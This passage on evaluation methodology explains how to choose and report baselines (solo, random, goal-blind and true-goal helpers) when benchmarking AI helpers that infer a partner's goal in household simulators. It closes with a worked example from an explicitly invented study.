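The last column is correct only if nothing else changes between the two rows being compared. CHAIC's random and goal-blind helpers use the same software to see, remember and move, so the 12-point gap between them in the task with no constraint comes from choosing better plans. In the household tasks of *MindZero*, Zhang and colleagues passed the inferred goals to the same planner, so differences in results between their inference methods come from the goals.

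They took that planner from *NOPA*, and it allows for doubt. Puig and colleagues designed it to score each possible subgoal, such as putting a plate on the table. Leaving out the weights and a penalty for disturbing the house, the score is:

Value = p × steps saved − steps the helper needs

Here p is the probability that the partner needs the subgoal, and the steps saved are how many fewer steps the helper could achieve it in than the partner. Suppose a subgoal would take the partner 28 steps and the helper 8, which saves 20. If p is 0.3, the value is −2 and the helper doesn't pursue the subgoal. If the helper has the true goal, p is 1 and the value is 12. The gap between the last two rows of the table therefore includes losses from hesitating as well as from guessing wrong.

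The order of the rows also affects how much credit each ingredient gets. Suppose skilled execution adds 2 points without the goal, the goal adds nothing without skill, and the two together add 25. Because the table adds skill first, the goal gets credit for 23 points. If researchers added the goal first, skill would get credit for all 25.

In a simulator, idle and random helpers take little computing time because they make no calls to a language model. If computing time is still short, researchers can drop the idle helper when a helper can't block or distract its partner. In NIABench, where the simulated person follows a fixed script, an idle robot saves exactly 0 steps. Researchers can also drop the random-action helper if the tested helper chooses between ready-made plans, because the random-plan helper is then the closer comparison.

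The solo and true-goal runs are the most important to keep, because they show whether the helper helped and whether the task left room for help.

Extra conditions are harder to add in a study with people, which may also need a sham assistant. *GOMA* (2024), a study of an assistant that works out what to tell its partner, tested five conditions with 12 participants. Each participant did one trial per condition, in random order, including one alone and one with a "goal-agnostic" assistant. This design gives a solo score for every participant, but only 12 trials per condition.

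### *Watch-And-Help* as a model

The 2020 *Watch-And-Help* study included five of the seven conditions. Its helper watches one recording of the main agent doing a task, then helps with the same task in a different apartment. Puig and colleagues tested 100 tasks five times each, with a limit of 250 steps.

One study ran the same planner with a random goal, an inferred goal and the true goal. With the true goal, it was the best helper apart from those that also knew the whole apartment. With the inferred goal, it still helped effectively. With a random goal, it did harm, and its goal conflicted with the main agent's in 40% of episodes. The true-goal version could also leave out whichever subgoal the main agent was about to pursue, so some of its lead may come from avoiding duplicate work.

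The random-action helper chose from about 167 possible actions at each step. It sometimes made the main agent faster, mainly by opening containers, which let the main agent see inside. However, its results did not differ significantly from those of the main agent alone (a difference of 1.38 standard errors, p = 0.17). The 95% interval for that difference extends to about 3.4 standard errors in one direction. Puig and colleagues present most of the scores in a chart, so it is hard to convert this to a number of steps.

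A helper trained to choose both its subgoals and its actions did no better than the random-action helper. A hybrid helper that used the same trained module to choose subgoals, but a planner to carry them out, gave effective help, so the first helper's problem was carrying out its subgoals. It usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it in the right place.

The random-goal planner differs from the random-action helper in two ways: it has planning skill, and it pursues one wrong goal throughout. Adding a random-plan helper to the study would separate these effects. This helper would use the same planner but pick a new subgoal at random each time.

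A baseline measured with a simulated partner that doesn't adapt can be too low, which makes the helper under test look better by comparison. Puig and colleagues ran 90 trials in which 12 people took the main agent's role. When the helper was the random-goal planner, people completed more tasks than the simulated partner did, because they noticed when the helper's actions conflicted with theirs and worked on other subgoals first. In one example, the simulated partner and the helper kept moving the same wine glass back and forth.

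Puig and colleagues also published a separate script for each of the five conditions, along with the simulator version the scripts require, so other researchers can rerun both the baselines and the best helper.

### What "random" leaves open

A random helper is a piece of software with settings, and each setting can change its score.

**Invalid actions.** The random helper in the *Smart Help* study by Cao and colleagues picks from all 373 commands, valid or not, for at most 30 steps. Suppose the main agent needs one particular command, such as opening the microwave, and that the command is useful at any point in the episode. The chance that the random helper picks it at least once is:

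1 − (372/373)³⁰ = 8%

Now suppose that researchers first remove the invalid commands, and 20 remain. The chance becomes:

1 − (19/20)³⁰ = 79%

Both helpers are random, so a results table could label either one "random". A trained helper that picks the command in 60% of episodes would beat the first by 52 percentage points and lose to the second by 19.

A random helper's behaviour depends on how long each action lasts. In *Watch-And-Help*, an action that heads for a known place moves the helper 1 metre, and the helper then chooses again. In an open space, a helper that moves 1 metre in a random direction at each of 250 steps typically ends up about 16 metres from where it started. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it typically ends up about 50 metres away. In a house, keeping each direction for longer would take the helper into more rooms and let it open more cupboards, but it might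 also block more doorways.

A helper that waits half the time does less good and less harm than one that always acts. If random actions mostly get in the way, letting a random helper wait more often will raise its score. In *Smart Help*, waiting is one of the 373 commands, so the random helper chooses it about once in 12 full-length episodes. Du and colleagues' example list of CHAIC plans has no option to wait.

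**Shared software.** CHAIC's random helper uses an object detector trained on 53 types of object that matter in the benchmark. When the helper picks "explore", its navigation software steers it towards unseen parts of the map. Much of the intelligent work therefore happens before or after the random choice.

A random helper that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 54% chance of failing all 12 runs of a study. *MindZero* runs each episode of its household tasks three times.

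By default, a study should give the random helper the same options as the tested helper. If the tested helper chooses from a filtered list and keeps each plan until it is complete, the random helper should too.

### Choosing the zero point

The share of headroom a helper closes depends on the baseline it is measured from. In CHAIC's furniture task, the GPT-4 helper closed 88% of the gap between the solo and oracle scores, but 75% (21 of 28 points) of the gap between the random and oracle scores.

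The table shows the same calculation for four tasks, with the goal-blind score as a third possible zero.

| Task | From solo | From random | From goal-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 88% | 75% | 36% |
| Obstacle | 66% | 54% | −13% |
| High goal location | 24% | 11% | 4% |
| No constraint | 50% | 52% | 8% |

The solo score is the right baseline for someone deciding whether to use a helper, because the alternative is no helper. The random-plan score is the right baseline for testing whether a method chooses plans well, because the random-plan helper has the same body and skills as the helper being tested. For testing whether the helper understands its partner, the right baseline is the goal-blind score. The GPT-4 helper scores below the goal-blind baseline in the obstacle task, although it was clearly useful there.

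Changing which baseline counts as zero can't change the order of helpers within one task, but it can change their order in an average over several tasks. Suppose helper A beats helper B by 8 points in one task and loses by 6 in another. The oracle scores 80 points above solo in the first task and 40 above it in the second. With solo as zero and the oracle as 100%, A leads by 10 percentage points in the first task and trails by 15 in the second, so B is ahead on average. Now suppose the random helper scores 40 points above solo in the first task and the same as solo in the second. With random as zero, A leads by 20 percentage points in the first task and still trails by 15 in the second, so A is ahead on average.

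A smaller headroom also makes the share less certain. If the scores are independent and R is the share, its standard error is approximately:

√(SE_helper² + R² × SE_oracle² + (1 − R)² × SE_zero²) / headroom

For the furniture task, this gives 88% with a standard error of 10 percentage points with the solo baseline as zero, and 75% with a standard error of 21 points with the random baseline as zero. The second standard error is larger because the headroom is less than half as large, while the underlying scores are about equally precise. The approximation breaks down when the headroom is only a few times its standard error, and it is then better to report only the gain in points.

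### Counting help directly

A team score measures what the pair achieved together. Some studies also measure how much work the helper did or how much effort it saved.

NIABench, the May 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, measures gain over solo as the number of steps the person is saved. Their own method saved 38 steps when the person made toast and 13 when the person got ready for bed. The results table doesn't give the number of steps the person took alone, so it is unclear which saving is proportionally larger. It also has no score for a robot that follows the benchmark's list of correct actions, which would show how many steps a robot could save.

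A study should report the success rate alongside steps saved, because if the robot's mistake ends a task early, the steps the person never took could count as saved. It should also keep the sign of each change when averaging, so that added steps offset saved ones. Zhang and colleagues report "mean absolute" savings, which probably means a number of steps rather than a percentage. If it meant the size of the change regardless of sign, a random robot that saved 5 steps in half the tasks and added 5 in the rest would score 5 instead of 0.

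A helper can also increase speed while lowering the completion rate. In a harder set of *Watch-And-Help* tasks, the main agent completed 95.4% of tasks alone and 88.6% with the planner that inferred its goal, even though the speedup with that planner was 0.21.

The helper's share of the work is a poor substitute for a random or solo baseline, because a helper can do a large share when its partner does little. In CHAIC's furniture task, the random helper did 73% of the pair's completed work and the oracle helper did 77%, although the pair delivered far more with the oracle.

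Another option is to check whether the helper chose the right action. NIABench compares the robot's choice with the labelled answer. The robot chooses from 20 candidate actions, so a random choice would match a given label at most 5% of the time. But choosing correctly may save little effort. In the television task, GPT-4 without special prompting chose correctly 32% of the time and saved 6 steps. A different prompting method raised its accuracy to 54% but saved only one more step.

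These measures can still detect a difference that looks small in a team score. In Cao and colleagues' *Smart Help* study, the helper trained without a penalty for unnecessary help stepped in 31.5% of the times the main agent needed help, compared with 5.7% for the random helper. This extra help raised the share of subgoals the pair completed only from 36.4% to 44.1%.

### What to report

- **Question:** Say which comparison answers the main question, and fix any equivalence margin before seeing the results.
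- **Partner:** Describe the main agent and give its solo score, including how often it completes the task.
- **Random helper:** List its actions, how it handles invalid ones, how long each lasts, whether it can wait and which software it shares with the tested helper.
- **Runs:** Use the same episodes in every condition, and give the number of episodes, runs per episode and training seeds.
- **Scores:** Print the averages and the intervals for the differences, even if a chart also shows them.
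- **Division of work:** Report the helper's and the partner's contributions separately.
- **Ratios:** Name the zero point beside every share of headroom.
- **Files:** Publish the score for each episode and the code for each baseline.

The table shows results from an invented study of a helper that infers its partner's goal. The study runs every condition five times in each of 200 houses. The researchers compare the helper with a random-plan helper and fix a margin of 3 points in advance. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of the wanted objects, and the last is in percentage points.

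| Condition | Delivered | By helper | By partner | Gain over solo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 50.0 | – | 50.0 | – |
| Idle helper | 49.2 | 0.0 | 49.2 | −0.8 (−2.4 to +0.8) |
| Random-action helper | 48.5 | 0.2 | 48.3 | −1.5 (−3.5 to +0.5) |
| Random-plan helper | 51.0 | 5.0 | 46.0 | +1.0 (−1.0 to +3.0) |
| Goal-blind helper | 60.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | +10.0 (+7.6 to +12.4) |
| Helper under test | 51.6 | 12.0 | 39.6 | +1.6 (−0.6 to +3.8) |
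| Same helper, true goal | 74.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 | +24.0 (+21.6 to +26.4) |

The tested helper scores 0.6 points more than the random-plan helper, with a 90% interval from −1.4 to +2.6. The interval fits inside the 3-point margin, so the two count as equal. By the same test, the random-plan helper counts as equal to no helper. The tested helper does not count as equal to no helper, because the 90% interval for its gain over the solo baseline is −0.2 to +3.4. Two small differences can add up to one larger than the margin, so researchers have to test each pair they want to call equal.

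It would be wrong to conclude that the helper learned nothing. It delivered more than twice as much as the random-plan helper, but its partner delivered 10.4 points less than when working alone. The helper may have been fetching objects that its partner would have fetched anyway, or getting in the way. A fair conclusion would be:

> The helper scored within 3 points of a helper that picks valid plans at random (difference +0.6, 90% interval −1.4 to +2.6). It is unclear whether the helper was better than no helper (+1.6, 95% interval −0.6 to +3.8). It scored 8.4 points below a simple helper that ignores the goal. When the same helper was given the true goal, it added 24 points, so the tasks left room for useful help. These results apply to one simulated partner.

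If the 90% interval for the comparison with the random-plan helper had run from −6 to +7, the first sentence would have to read, "The study was too small to show whether the helper is better than, worse than or about as good as one that picks valid plans at random."
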